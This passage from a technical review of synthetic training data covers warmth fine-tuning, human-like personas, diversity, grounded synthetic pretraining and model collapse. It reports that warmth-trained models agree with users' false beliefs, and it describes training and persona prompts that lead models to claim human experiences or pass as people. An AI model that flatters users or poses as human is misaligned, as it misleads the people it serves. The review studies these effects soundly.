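The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on all four factual tests. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. Warmth training raised them by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions (MedQA), 8.4 on common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on general knowledge (TriviaQA). In a regression that allowed for differences between models and tests, the average rise was 7.4 points, and the odds of a wrong answer were about 1.5 times as high as before. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but none of the four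 averages on plain questions reaches 10. The researchers left out answers in which a model declined or said it did not know, except on disinformation, where they counted refusals as correct. The figures therefore mostly measure factual precision and don't show whether warm models abstain less.

The Oxford Internet Institute's press summary, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026), gives an example. A user who expressed no doubt asked whether the Apollo moon landings were authentic. The original model answered yes, but the warm one answered that there were "lots of differing opinions".

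Personal remarks in the question often widened the gap between warm and original models. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user also mentioned feeling sad. It was about 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Researchers call the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken view sycophancy. But the gap narrowed to 5.2 points when users expressed deference to the model.

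The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU and on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often. The larger models seem to have kept their knowledge but used it less reliably in conversation, which is the opposite of what training that draws out knowledge would do. A developer who ran only the standard benchmarks would have missed this change.

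Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting each other. A model that has learned this association from human text may become more accommodating when training makes it warmer, even if every fact in the training answers is correct. They didn't test this explanation. The rewriting prompt may also have contributed directly, because it included instructions to reassure users and validate their feelings. Reassuring someone often involves making a claim, so the rewriting may have changed the content of the answers as well as their style.

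### Whether warmth itself is to blame

Fine-tuning on almost any new text can damage a model. To rule this out as the cause of the warm models' errors, Ibrahim and colleagues also trained Qwen, GPT-4o and the larger Llama on cold versions of the same conversations. GPT-4o had made these by removing the warmth from the warm answers, so any factual errors introduced when the answers were made warm would probably have carried over. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. The cold models also made fewer errors than the warm models, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the comparisons.

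However, a cold style could itself improve accuracy, which would hide damage done by the data. Training on ChatGPT's original answers would be a better control. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) used this control with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and a dataset about ten times as large (15,870 conversations). Each cell below gives the percentage scores before fine-tuning, after training on the original answers, and after training on warm ones, in that order. MASK tests whether a model's answers under pressure contradict the beliefs it states without pressure.

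| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 66, 64, 60 | 54, 49, 45 | 49, 35, 44 |
| TruthfulQA | 74, 65, 65 | 82, 73, 76 | 73, 70, 71 |
| MedQA | 59, 57, 56 | 66, 63, 62 | 68, 58, 59 |
| MASK | 50, 34, 42 | 31, 63, 65 | 68, 42, 57 |

The warm answers led to a lower score than the original answers in only four of the twelve cases. Shi and colleagues conclude that the root cause is the mismatch between long chat conversations and short test questions, rather than warmth.

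That conclusion is probably right for small models trained on a lot of chat, but it seems too broad as a reply to the Oxford study. The reply used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, whereas the Oxford researchers had found the harm in open-ended answers and little change on the multiple-choice MMLU. The reply's sycophancy test could show almost no harm because the three models resisted the user's view only 4% to 6% of the time before training. A warm system prompt also lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on TriviaQA from 73.2% to 62.0%. Forgetting can't explain this drop, since a prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, but exact-match scoring may again have penalised chattier answers.

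Shi and colleagues then replaced the chat data with 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions. Warm training on these examples changed scores on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA by at most 3 points, but honesty on MASK fell by 23 points for Llama, 9 for Qwen and 13 for DeepSeek. All three models scored higher on MASK after training on answers whose tone varied with the subject, such as direct for mathematics and warm for emotional support, than after warm training. The sizes of the falls are uncertain because the test had only 125 questions and Qwen's score had doubled after training on either kind of chat.

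Both groups may be right about their own models. Training on mismatched text can damage small models whatever its tone, and training for warmth can also make models more reluctant to contradict the user. To separate the two effects, someone would need to train large models on original, warm and cold versions of the same answers and test them all with open-ended questions.

Results from prompting also suggest that the effect of a friendly manner depends on the model. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) describes prompting models with 275 personas that varied in agreeableness. About 95% of the personas made Gemma 3 1B more sycophantic than it was with no persona, but most made Llama 3.1 8B more truthful.

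*FIGS* (2026) scores warmth and unwarranted agreement separately in eight current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. With an ordinary prompt, the models were often sycophantic but rarely cold. A prompt to put accuracy first made all eight less sycophantic, but made seven significantly more likely to withhold warmth that the situation called for. So even in current models, a simple instruction to improve on one measure tends to worsen the other.

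### Casual answers that readers call more human

In *Enhancing Human-Like Responses in Large Language Models*, Çalık and Akkus (2025) used direct preference optimization to train three assistants of 8 to 12 billion parameters to sound human. Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters wrote questions, and the 70-billion version answered each one twice. One prompt told it to chat like a friend, share stories and not bother to mention that it was an AI. The other asked for a formal, impersonal answer. This produced 10,884 preference pairs covering 256 topics, with the casual answer always marked as better. Because the same model wrote both answers, the labels gave information about tone but not about which answer was more accurate.

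The pairs differ in more than tone. In one preferred answer, the model recounts advice from its grandmother. In another, it tells a user who struggles with meditation, "I've been there too". Some of the rejected answers correctly state that a language model has no personal experiences. Not every preferred answer claims human experience, and in one the model calls itself a chatbot. But where the two answers differ on this point, training pushes the model away from a true statement about itself.

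Çalık and Akkus tested the training by asking online visitors to compare pairs of anonymous answers to 500 questions, one from a trained model and one from its original, and pick the more human-like. Voters picked the trained Llama 89.6% of the time, the trained Qwen 89.5% and the trained Mistral 79.6%. The study collected 2,000 votes, but its description of the vote doesn't give the number of voters. Most voters were high-school students who were not native English speakers, recruited through a link shared in student communities, and some were adults.

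The vote shows only that the training changed how the models came across. None of the answers came from a person, so voters were choosing which of two models' answers seemed more human. The test questions came from the same process as the training questions, some of which asked about the model's own daily routine. An answer with a disclaimer that it came from a machine will naturally lose such a comparison, and Çalık and Akkus name these disclaimers as a notable weakness of the original models.

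Average scores on six standard benchmarks fell by 1.2 points for Llama, 0.2 for Qwen and 0.65 for Mistral. Nearly all of the loss came from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. Llama lost 9.1 points on IFEval, Qwen 3.0 and Mistral 9.3. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rose by 0.03 to 1.24 points. Çalık and Akkus conclude that the models lost no noticeable accuracy. That conclusion looks premature because none of the six benchmarks tests what a model asserts in open conversation, where the Oxford study found that warm models made errors.

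The review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky in which readers preferred less human-like text in many settings. Voting for an answer as the more human-like one therefore doesn't show that readers want it.

### Persona prompts in Turing tests

The three-party Turing test is stricter because an interrogator chats with both a person and a machine and decides which is the person. Interrogators who can't tell them apart pick the machine about half the time. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen report that GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 405B passed when prompted to adopt a humanlike persona. Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be human in 73% of games, according to the summary of earlier tests in *Who are you?* (2026).

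Without the persona prompt, the same two models did not pass reliably. Their results were indistinguishable from those of people in a study with participants recruited online, but not in a study with undergraduates. The models' parameters were identical in both conditions, so the prompt accounts for the difference. Earlier training still matters, because it determines what a prompt can bring out. In previous work by Jones and Bergen, judges called GPT-4 human in 49.7% of games with the best prompt they found, compared with 66% for actual people.

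Short conversations already make it hard to tell a model from a person. *Who are you?* describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a model given a persona. Players who faced a model identified it correctly only 60% of the time.

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* notes that developers could fine-tune a model to behave as it does under a successful persona prompt. Çalık and Akkus did something similar when they generated answers with a persona prompt and then trained models on those answers without the prompt. They didn't compare their models with real people, so it is unknown whether such training would be enough for a model to pass the Turing test.

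Training doesn't always work better than prompting, either. Krabbe and Shi (2026), in *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?*, fine-tuned two small models on social media posts and dialogues labelled by personality. Three LLM judges rated the fine-tuned models no better than the original models at playing different personalities, but the judges agreed so little that this is weak evidence.

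A model passes a Turing test by claiming to be a person, so the test may even reward convincing lies.

### Variety across many texts

Interrogators judge one conversation at a time, but statistical closeness to human writing depends on many texts together, including how much they differ from one another. In *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (2023), Guo and colleagues trained models over several rounds on text from earlier models. Most of their measures of diversity declined, and variety of sentence structure declined most. They believe synthetic training text reduces diversity of form more than diversity of content.

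The models' perplexity also fell from round to round. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\!\left(\frac{\mathcal{L}(\theta)}{H}\right)$$

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens among which the model is choosing. A lower value normally means better prediction, but here the researchers suspected that the models were overfitting and losing the rarer forms in human text. The gap in diversity between people and models was large in story writing, where a writer has many choices. Even in scientific abstracts, which leave less room for variety, the models' sentence structures eventually became less diverse than people's. Repeated training on purely synthetic text is a severe test, and a single round that mixes in human writing may do much less harm.

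*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Jiang and colleagues, claims more broadly that language models answer open-ended requests so similarly that they threaten human creativity in the long term. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute much of the evidence in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They tried several methods of analysis and did not find the pattern in the earlier paper's best-known example, that models' metaphors for time fall into just two clusters.

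Schaeffer and colleagues also object to the baseline, which was the similarity between answers to unrelated prompts. Two metaphors for time will resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe, whoever writes them. Some similarity remained under a stricter baseline, and they leave open whether the hivemind effect is real. They found that prompting reliably made answers more diverse, contrary to the claim that only changes in training would help. Similar answers from finished models can't show that synthetic data caused the similarity, because those models also share much of their human-written training text and many training methods.

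The evidence for "more human" therefore depends on what the phrase means. Persona prompts can make readers mistake a model for a person, and the vote on casual answers gives weaker support for a similar effect from training. Neither result shows that readers prefer such answers. The Oxford raters found the trained models warmer, but this does not show that they preferred the models or took them for people. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that repeated training on synthetic text makes a model's writing statistically less like human writing. A model could pass for a person in any single chat even if its chats were far more alike than those of different people.

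## Pretraining on text that models write, from memory or from sources

Because a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, synthetic text used at that stage can teach it a lot, whether true or false. A generator asked only to write a textbook chapter on volcanoes has to rely on memory. If it is also given an encyclopedia article about volcanoes, it can include facts from the article that it had not learned.

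### Textbooks written from memory

Microsoft's Phi models are the best-known products of the first method. Phi-1.5, from 2023, had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained mostly on synthetic textbooks. It matched the scores of much larger models, according to *It's All Training*, but later Phi models went back to including selected web pages. Abdin, Aneja and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, describe a model whose pretraining still relied heavily on synthetic text. They used filtered human text both as training data and as seeds from which a generator wrote new text.

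Abdin and colleagues argue that synthetic text has advantages over human text as training data. A person writing out a proof may skip several steps, so a model trained on the proof has to predict a token that depends on reasoning missing from the text. A language model chooses each token based on the tokens before it, so its text is easier for a student model to follow. Abdin and colleagues compare this to "spoonfeeding". Synthetic text also tends to be closer to the format developers want a model to answer in.

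This argument is plausible for reasoning but much weaker for isolated facts. When a generator writes a little-known person's year of birth from memory, the year is right only if the generator has learned it or guesses it by chance. A generator that hasn't learned the year may give a different one in every chapter, or the same wrong one in all of them. The consistent error is worse for the student model, which can learn it as easily as the correct year.

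The Phi-4 researchers seem to have held a similar view. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) report in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* that the Phi-4 researchers argued that textbook-style data particularly helps reasoning when the training budget is large and more web text adds little. The Phi-4 researchers also acknowledged that such data may leave a model with limited factual grounding and make it more likely to hallucinate.

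### Textbooks compared with rewritten web pages

Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters and up to 200 billion tokens each, to compare kinds of synthetic text. A Mistral model with 7 billion parameters produced three of these kinds: web pages rewritten in clear prose like Wikipedia's, questions and answers made from web pages, and textbook chapters written from keywords and outlines drawn from web pages. The first two kinds take their facts from the original page, while the textbook chapters take their topics from the web but most of their facts from Mistral's memory.

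The researchers mixed each kind with ordinary web text in different proportions and measured the loss on held-out human writing. For a model of fixed size, the loss followed a simple curve:

$$\hat{\mathcal L}(D)=\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

Here $D$ is the number of training tokens, $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, and $B$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each mixture. Curves fitted to runs of up to 100 billion tokens predicted the loss at 200 billion with an average error of 0.41%.

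At larger data budgets, models trained on one third rewritten pages and two thirds web text needed only a tenth to a fifth as many tokens to reach the same loss as models trained on web text alone. Training only on rewritten pages did not reduce the number of tokens needed.

Training only on textbooks led to notably higher loss on many kinds of text, especially with small data budgets. A mix with one third textbooks began to beat plain web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mix with two thirds did worse than plain web text. In a finer search, the best share of rewritten pages settled at around 30%, while the best share of textbooks was often below 5% in smaller runs and grew with scale. Kang and colleagues note that the textbook results fit predictions of model collapse, the decline of models trained on other models' output, but the results for rewritten pages do not.

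These results measure training efficiency, and a lower loss doesn't show that a model has learned more facts. Kang and colleagues name the lack of other benchmarks as a limitation. Training on their textbooks may have worked badly because the style was narrow, the facts were wrong, or both. The speed-up over web text might be smaller with a carefully filtered corpus, since the web pages they used were unfiltered and rewriting them removes a lot of noise.

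The experiment on generator size is more informative about where facts come from. Kang and colleagues had Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters rewrite the same web pages, then trained a small model on the results. Text from the 8-billion-parameter model was better than text from the 3-billion one. The 70-billion-parameter model did no better than the 8-billion one, and did consistently worse for the clear-prose style. That makes sense if a generator only needs to read the page correctly, which a medium-sized model can already do, and knowing more about the world doesn't help. They didn't repeat the test for textbooks, where a generator's own knowledge should matter most.

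They also counted word frequencies. Unfiltered web text had the widest vocabulary and was closest to the held-out writing, but it didn't give the lowest loss. Similarity to human writing, at least in single-word frequencies, was a poor guide to which text would train the better model.

### Why one statement of a fact is not enough

A source document can supply correct facts, but a model that trains on it once may be unable to use them. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, distinguish storing knowledge from extracting it. A model may complete a sentence from its training text word for word and still fail to answer a question about it.

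Suppose a biography of an invented chemist contains this sentence: "Born in Uppsala in 1911, Ada Lindqvist joined the Karlsen laboratory in 1936." Let $a$ be the answer the model should learn, 1936, and let $c_1,\dots,c_m$ be the words that come before it in $m$ different statements of the fact. The average loss on the answer is

$$-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log\pi_\theta(a\mid c_j)$$

If the biography's sentence is the only statement, $m$ is 1, and the model can lower the loss by linking 1936 to anything in that sentence, such as Uppsala, 1911, or the exact sequence of words. None of these appears when a user asks, "When did Lindqvist start working for Karlsen?"

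Now suppose the training text restates the fact in fifty ways. An obituary leaves out Uppsala, a history of the laboratory leaves out 1911, and in an interview Karlsen recalls the year he hired her. All fifty contexts share only the combination of Lindqvist and the idea of joining the laboratory. Linking 1936 to that combination lowers the loss on every statement, and the user's question contains the same combination.

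Word order also matters, because models learn only to predict later tokens from earlier ones. The biography's sentence gives a model practice in predicting the year from the name, but not the name from the year. This is one reason for the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" struggles to learn "B is A". A restatement such as "In 1936 the Karlsen laboratory hired Ada Lindqvist" gives practice in the other direction.

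According to *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024), a model needs hundreds to thousands of varied statements of a fact to learn it. The web has that many for the capital of France, but not for a detail in a company manual. Repeating the same page doesn't fully make up for the lack of variety. *It's All Training* cites a 2024 finding by Maini and colleagues that models memorise web text better when it is rewritten than when it is repeated word for word.

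### Writing about how things in a document are related

Yang and colleagues developed EntiGraph to teach a model the contents of a small set of documents. First, a language model reads a document and lists its important entities, such as people, places and concepts. Then it receives the document again with two or three of those entities and writes about how they are related in that document.

The Lindqvist biography might yield Lindqvist, Karlsen, Uppsala and a particular dye she discovered. One prompt would ask about Lindqvist and the dye, and another about Karlsen, Uppsala and the dye. The year 1936 might turn up in several of the resulting texts, each time for a different reason. The number of combinations grows quickly. For $n$ entities, the number of pairs and triples is

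$$\binom{n}{2}+\binom{n}{3}$$

which comes to 1,330 for a document with 20 entities.

The test used 265 articles and short books from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, with about 1.3 million tokens in total. GPT-4 turned these into 455 million tokens, about 350 for each original token. The researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 3 8B on this text, mixed with some general text to limit forgetting. They then asked 4,609 four-option questions, each naming the article it was about. Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, a doctoral thesis that includes this work, gives the results:

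| Model | Source text available during the test | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | none | 39.5 |
| Llama 3 8B after EntiGraph training | none | 56.2 |
| GPT-4 | none | 51.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | retrieved passages | 60.4 |
| Llama 3 8B after EntiGraph training | retrieved passages | 62.6 |
| GPT-4 | the whole article | 86.1 |

EntiGraph training raised accuracy by 16.7 points, about 80% of the 20.9-point gain from letting the original model look up passages in the books. Combining the two raised accuracy more than either did alone.

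The control models make this result convincing. Training directly on the 265 texts left Llama 3 slightly worse than before. Yang suggests that the texts were too narrow or stated each fact in too few ways. Training on repeated paraphrases of the texts helped, but the gains grew much more slowly, and the researchers stopped at 38 million tokens because the gap was already clear. A paraphrase of the Lindqvist biography changes the wording but keeps the same facts next to each other in much the same order, while EntiGraph brings together facts that appear pages apart in the biography.

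GPT-4 knew more than the student, so the student might have learned from GPT-4's memory rather than from the books. To check this, the researchers repeated the procedure using text generated by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model about as capable as the student. The student's accuracy was lower than with GPT-4's text but improved at the same rate as the amount of text grew. After 334 million tokens, the student scored higher than GPT-4 had when tested without access to the books. This is strong evidence that most of the new knowledge came from the books. The result also agrees with Kang and colleagues' finding that a generator working from a source needn't be very large.

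With either generator, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of synthetic text, so each doubling added about the same number of points. Yang explains this with a simple model in which each new text makes some additional relations available to the student. Accuracy then follows a sum of exponential curves, which has the general form

$$\text{accuracy}(t)=a+\sum_i w_i\left(1-e^{-t/\tau_i}\right)$$

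where $t$ is the amount of synthetic text, $a$ is the accuracy at the start, and each term is a group of questions that the text covers at its own speed $\tau_i$ and that add $w_i$ in the end. Growth is fast at first, then logarithmic as only the harder relations remain, and finally it levels off. It has to level off because the books contain only so much information, however often a generator rearranges it.

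Multiple-choice questions can't show what a model will claim in its own words, so the researchers also asked the models to summarize the articles from memory. They gave the EntiGraph model and the model trained on the raw texts some general training in following instructions. GPT-4 then split each summary into separate claims and checked them against the article. When the researchers asked for longer summaries, the model trained on the raw texts mostly added false claims. The EntiGraph model added many more claims that were both true and important and only a few more false ones, so in this case better answers did reflect more knowledge.

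#### Errors in the generated text

A model that writes from a source document can still depart from it. The researchers hand-labelled 150 sentences sampled from the EntiGraph text and judged 53.2% to be subjective, such as interpretations of a character's motives. The source supported 94.4% of the rest (95% confidence interval 88.9% to 98.6%).

The people who built the method labelled about 70 sentences to get that percentage, and found about four unsupported. At that rate, if sentences average 25 tokens, the full corpus contains several hundred thousand unsupported factual sentences.

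Scattered errors probably do less harm than that number suggests. The generator reads 1936 in the biography every time it writes about Lindqvist's career, but it is unlikely to repeat a random error, so the correct year would appear in far more contexts than any wrong one. Misreading a passage the same way every time would do more harm, and a sample of 150 sentences is too small to show how often this happens.

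### Letting the model choose how to study

EntiGraph applies one strategy to every document. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) instead have a model choose the strategies for each document. The model first reads the document and proposes ways to study it, then carries out each proposal to produce training text. The researchers used two versions of the prompt for proposing strategies, one of which asks for strategies suited to a particular task.

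For the Lindqvist biography, a model might propose a timeline of her career, a set of quiz questions, or a comparison with other chemists at the laboratory. The timeline would put 1936 between two other dates, and the quiz would include a question with 1936 as the answer. Lin and colleagues argue that people learn best by combining several strategies, and that a model may too. They found that the strategies proposed with their method included many from earlier work, such as paraphrasing, question writing and concept maps. The advantage over any single method is that the strategies fit the document. A timeline, for example, is more useful for studying a biography than a theorem.

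The method also works on a large scale. *It's All Training* reports that Lin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on a trillion tokens of study material based on Wikipedia, roughly a hundred times as many tokens as English Wikipedia contains, and that it beat much larger models at answering factual questions from memory. So a model with 8 billion parameters can hold far more of an encyclopedia than it learns from ordinary pretraining, provided that it trains on a very large number of restatements.

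### An encyclopedia rewritten as questions and answers

EntiGraph and Active Reading add knowledge to an existing model. *It's All Training*, a study led by the French company Pleias, used grounded text to train models from scratch. Its corpus, SYNTH, starts from 58,698 Wikipedia articles, of which 50,000 come from Wikipedia editors' list of the most important subjects. The others cover law, medicine and chemistry. The collection also includes some recipes and a few documents about the models themselves.

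The pipeline first cuts the articles into passages. It uses every section of the 10,000 most important articles, but only the opening summary of the other 40,000 on the editors' list. A fine-tuned version of Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 then writes questions about each passage 100 times. The pipeline randomly chooses the type of question, its difficulty and language, and the kind of person asking, because simply prompting a model for varied questions had produced many similar ones.

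The same draw decides what sort of answer the question should have. Eighty per cent of the questions should have an ordinary answer and 10% a negative one, while 5% are absurd and 5% are ambiguous. Questions in the last three groups call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge. For example, a user might ask why Lindqvist left the Karlsen laboratory in 1935, and a good answer would point out that she didn't join until 1936.

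A second fine-tuned model receives the question, the passage and the most similar other passage in the collection, and writes a reasoning trace followed by an answer. The trace uses a compact notation with symbols that mark claims as certain or uncertain. Most of the corpus gives the student the question, the trace and the answer but not the passage, so the student has to learn to recall the facts. Other tasks supply passages and require answers with citations, and the corpus also includes exercises in arithmetic, editing and creative writing.

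The reason to restrict a model to so few articles is that its memory is limited. *It's All Training* cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li that models can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, or about 1.2 billion bits for a model with 600 million parameters. They also found that when training text contained seven parts junk to one part useful knowledge, the capacity for useful knowledge fell by a factor of 20. For a small model, excluding unneeded text from training may therefore matter as much as including useful text.

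#### The same model trained on other text

To find out what the data contributes, the Pleias researchers compared their 600-million-parameter model with the two control models described earlier, one trained on English Wikipedia about 17 times over and the other on educational PDF documents.

The SYNTH model averaged 42.2% on 22 multiple-choice tests. The Wikipedia model averaged 26.1% and the PDF model 25.1%, about what guessing would give. On eight tests with open-ended answers, the SYNTH model scored 24.3%, the Wikipedia model 10.2% and the PDF model 13.5%.

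The comparison with Wikipedia fits the argument that restating facts makes them retrievable. English Wikipedia should contain nearly all the articles that SYNTH is based on, so the Wikipedia model was trained on the same facts and many more, but on each in only one form. The comparison isn't a clean test, though, because SYNTH also contains reasoning, multiple-choice practice and a great deal of question answering. The skills behind it come partly from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote the examples for fine-tuning the two generators. The control models were also fine-tuned only briefly on the answer format, which may not have been enough for them to catch up.

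The training budgets were similar, but they exclude the compute used to generate the text. Including its share of that compute, the SYNTH model took 2,379 GPU-hours, against about 945 for the Wikipedia model. Training more models on the same corpus would lower each model's share.

#### Precision on subjects the models had studied

In the main factual test, each model answered the question "What do you know about [subject]?" for 500 subjects from the seed articles. DeepSeek-V3.2 split each answer into claims and labelled each claim as supported by the source text, contradicted by it, or inconclusive. In the table, "supported" is the share of all claims that the source supports, averaged over subjects. Precision leaves out the inconclusive claims.

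| Model | Training tokens | Supported (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 36 trillion | 31.6 | 65.7 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 5 trillion | 29.5 | 77.4 |
| SYNTH model, 600M | 158 billion | 41.7 | 79.3 |
| OLMoE (7B, 1B active) | 5.1 trillion | 33.4 | 82.6 |
| DeepSeek-MoE (16B, 2.8B active) | 2 trillion | 38.3 | 82.9 |
| SYNTH model (13B, 1B active) | 50 billion | 46.3 | 81.7 |

The last three are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

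The researchers claim that their models lead on both measures in every size group, but in their table, OLMoE and DeepSeek-MoE both have slightly higher precision than the large SYNTH model. The differences are within the margin of error, so the result is best read as a tie. That is still impressive, because the SYNTH model was trained on about a hundredth as many tokens as OLMoE.

The SYNTH models are far ahead in the "supported" column, but that result is harder to interpret. According to an appendix, the test checked claims against the seed passages, not the full articles. If a model trained on the web says something true about Lindqvist that appears only later in her article, the claim counts as inconclusive and lowers the model's score. A SYNTH model learned about her from those seed passages, so its claims are more likely to match them. Precision avoids most of this problem, and on precision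 the advantage over Phi-4-mini shrinks to two points. Phi-4-mini is six times the size of the 600-million-parameter model, but nobody trained it for this set of subjects.

A small model can know some subjects well and still lack broad knowledge. The 600-million-parameter model correctly answered 24.0% of the questions in TriviaQA but only 1.9% in SimpleQA, which is much harder.

The researchers didn't report the precision of the two control models trained on Wikipedia and PDFs. The models in the table differ in size, architecture and fine-tuning as well as in data, so it is uncertain how much of the precision comes from grounded synthetic text.

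#### Subjects outside the seed articles

A better test of honesty is what a model does when it reaches the end of its knowledge. The researchers chose 600 other Wikipedia articles, similar to the seed articles in popularity and in the share about people, and asked the same question about them. Here precision covers only answers in which the model made an attempt:

| | Large SYNTH model | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
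| Abstained on seed subjects (%) | 19.8 | 0.8 |
| Abstained on other subjects (%) | 66.8 | 7.2 |
| Precision on seed subjects (%) | 81.8 | 82.7 |
| Precision on other subjects (%) | 61.7 | 81.1 |
| Supported claims about other subjects | 960 | 10,581 |
| Contradicted claims about other subjects | 596 | 2,459 |

The SYNTH model abstained more than three times as often on subjects it hadn't studied as on those it had. This is a real change in behaviour, which the imitation models of 2023 probably wouldn't have learned from ChatGPT's confident answers. The training text mentioned some of the unstudied subjects in passing. On the 302 whose titles never appeared there, the model abstained even more often, 74% of the time.

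However, the model was still far from reliable. It attempted an answer for a third of the unfamiliar subjects, and nearly four in ten of the checkable claims in those answers were wrong. It also abstained on a fifth of the subjects it had been trained on. Even the answers counted as abstentions contained 299 contradicted claims, so an answer that says "I'm not certain" may still include errors.

OLMoE's low abstention rate doesn't show that it was less honest, because it had trained on trillions of tokens of web text, which covers many of these subjects. Its precision also barely fell. It made about four times as many false claims as the SYNTH model but eleven times as many true ones, so which model is better depends on how much harm a false claim does. Comparing how reliably the models abstain when they lack information would require subjects absent from both models' training data, such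 as the invented terms in *PhantomBench*.

### What might teach a model to abstain

The Pleias researchers credit the training questions that call for a refusal, correction or hedge. That is plausible, since a model trained only on confident answers learns to guess. But they didn't train a model without those questions, and the reasoning traces could also have contributed.

They did test the traces, by training a second 600-million-parameter model on the same questions and answers without them. Its factual recall fell by only half a point on average over five tests, but its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell from 42.6% to 33.5%. It did better on one test where the model has to deal with conflicting information. They trained each version only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance, but the results suggest that the traces affect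 how a model uses its knowledge more than how much it has.

The certainty symbols in the large SYNTH model's traces also gave some indication of how well supported its answers were. When a trace contained mostly symbols for certainty, 50% of the claims in the answer had support, compared with 41% when it contained mostly symbols for uncertainty. Uncertain traces were also followed by answers with fewer claims. The smallest model, with 56 million parameters, also made fewer claims when its trace was uncertain, but those claims were no less accurate than usual, so its symbols did not show which answers were less reliable.

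### Whether grounding is enough

*It's All Training* criticises EntiGraph and Active Reading because neither checks the generated text against its source, so the generator's errors can reach the student model. The criticism is fair, but it seems to apply to SYNTH too. SYNTH's generator is given the passage when it writes an answer, as EntiGraph's is, and the researchers describe no separate step that compares the answer with the passage. They also don't report how accurate the training text is. EntiGraph's figure of 94.4% comes from a small sample, but SYNTH has no comparable figure.

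In one trial, training on text generated from sources made a model more accurate about telecommunications. Researchers generated about 460 million tokens from technical standards and related Wikipedia articles, and trained a 600-million-parameter model further on them. Its score on a multiple-choice telecommunications test rose from 41.6% to 56.7%, and the share of its claims about the standards that were supported rose from 21.5% to 38.8%. Much of the improvement came from expanding acronyms correctly, where the model had previously tended to invent plausible expansions.

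Fluency alone can't supply a fact such as an acronym, so these gains can't be only a matter of style. However, the trial had no control model trained on the original standards, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from restating them and how much from training on their content at all. More than 60% of the model's claims about the standards still lacked support. Some of these may be true but not covered by the reference text, and an engineer would have to look up each one to find out.

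## Training a model on its own answers, unfiltered or fact-checked

When a model trains on text it wrote from memory, no source document adds new facts, and the result depends on whether anything separates the true answers from the false ones. Researchers have tried this kind of training both without a filter and with an automatic fact-checker.

### How a rare fact disappears

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) considered what may happen once models write much of the text that later models learn from. They found that training indiscriminately on model-written text causes irreversible defects, and that rare content is especially likely to be lost. They describe this as model collapse, in which each generation's output pollutes the next generation's training data.

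A small example shows why. Suppose a training set has 1,000 sentences, and two of them state that the invented chemist Ada Lindqvist joined her laboratory in 1936. A model that learns these frequencies perfectly will state the fact in 0.2% of its own sentences. It then writes 1,000 sentences to train the next model. On average two of them will state the fact, but by chance there could be four, or none. The probability of none is

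$$(1-0.002)^{1000}\approx 0.135$$

If the fact is missing from one model's text, the next model can't learn it or reproduce it. The risk is similar in every later generation, and a lost fact can't be recovered. The chance that the fact has been lost is about 14% after one generation, 54% after five and 71% after ten. A fact that started in 50 of the 1,000 sentences would almost certainly survive all ten. No model in this example makes a mistake, so sampling alone causes the loss.

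The example discards the original sentences after the first generation. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argues that collapse depends on this assumption. Collapse no longer occurred when each model trained on the real text plus all the synthetic text so far. In the example, the two original sentences would then stay in the training set, so the fact could become rarer but couldn't disappear. At worst, they would be two sentences among 11,000 after ten generations.

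A model that avoids collapse has not necessarily improved, though. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, cite work by Dohmatob and colleagues which finds that collapse can persist unless the synthetic share of the data shrinks to zero. Researchers disagree partly because they use "model collapse" to mean different things. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* identifies at least four related phenomena in the literature, including errors that grow without limit and a loss of variety, and a fix for one does not necessarily fix the others.

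### Three rounds of self-training

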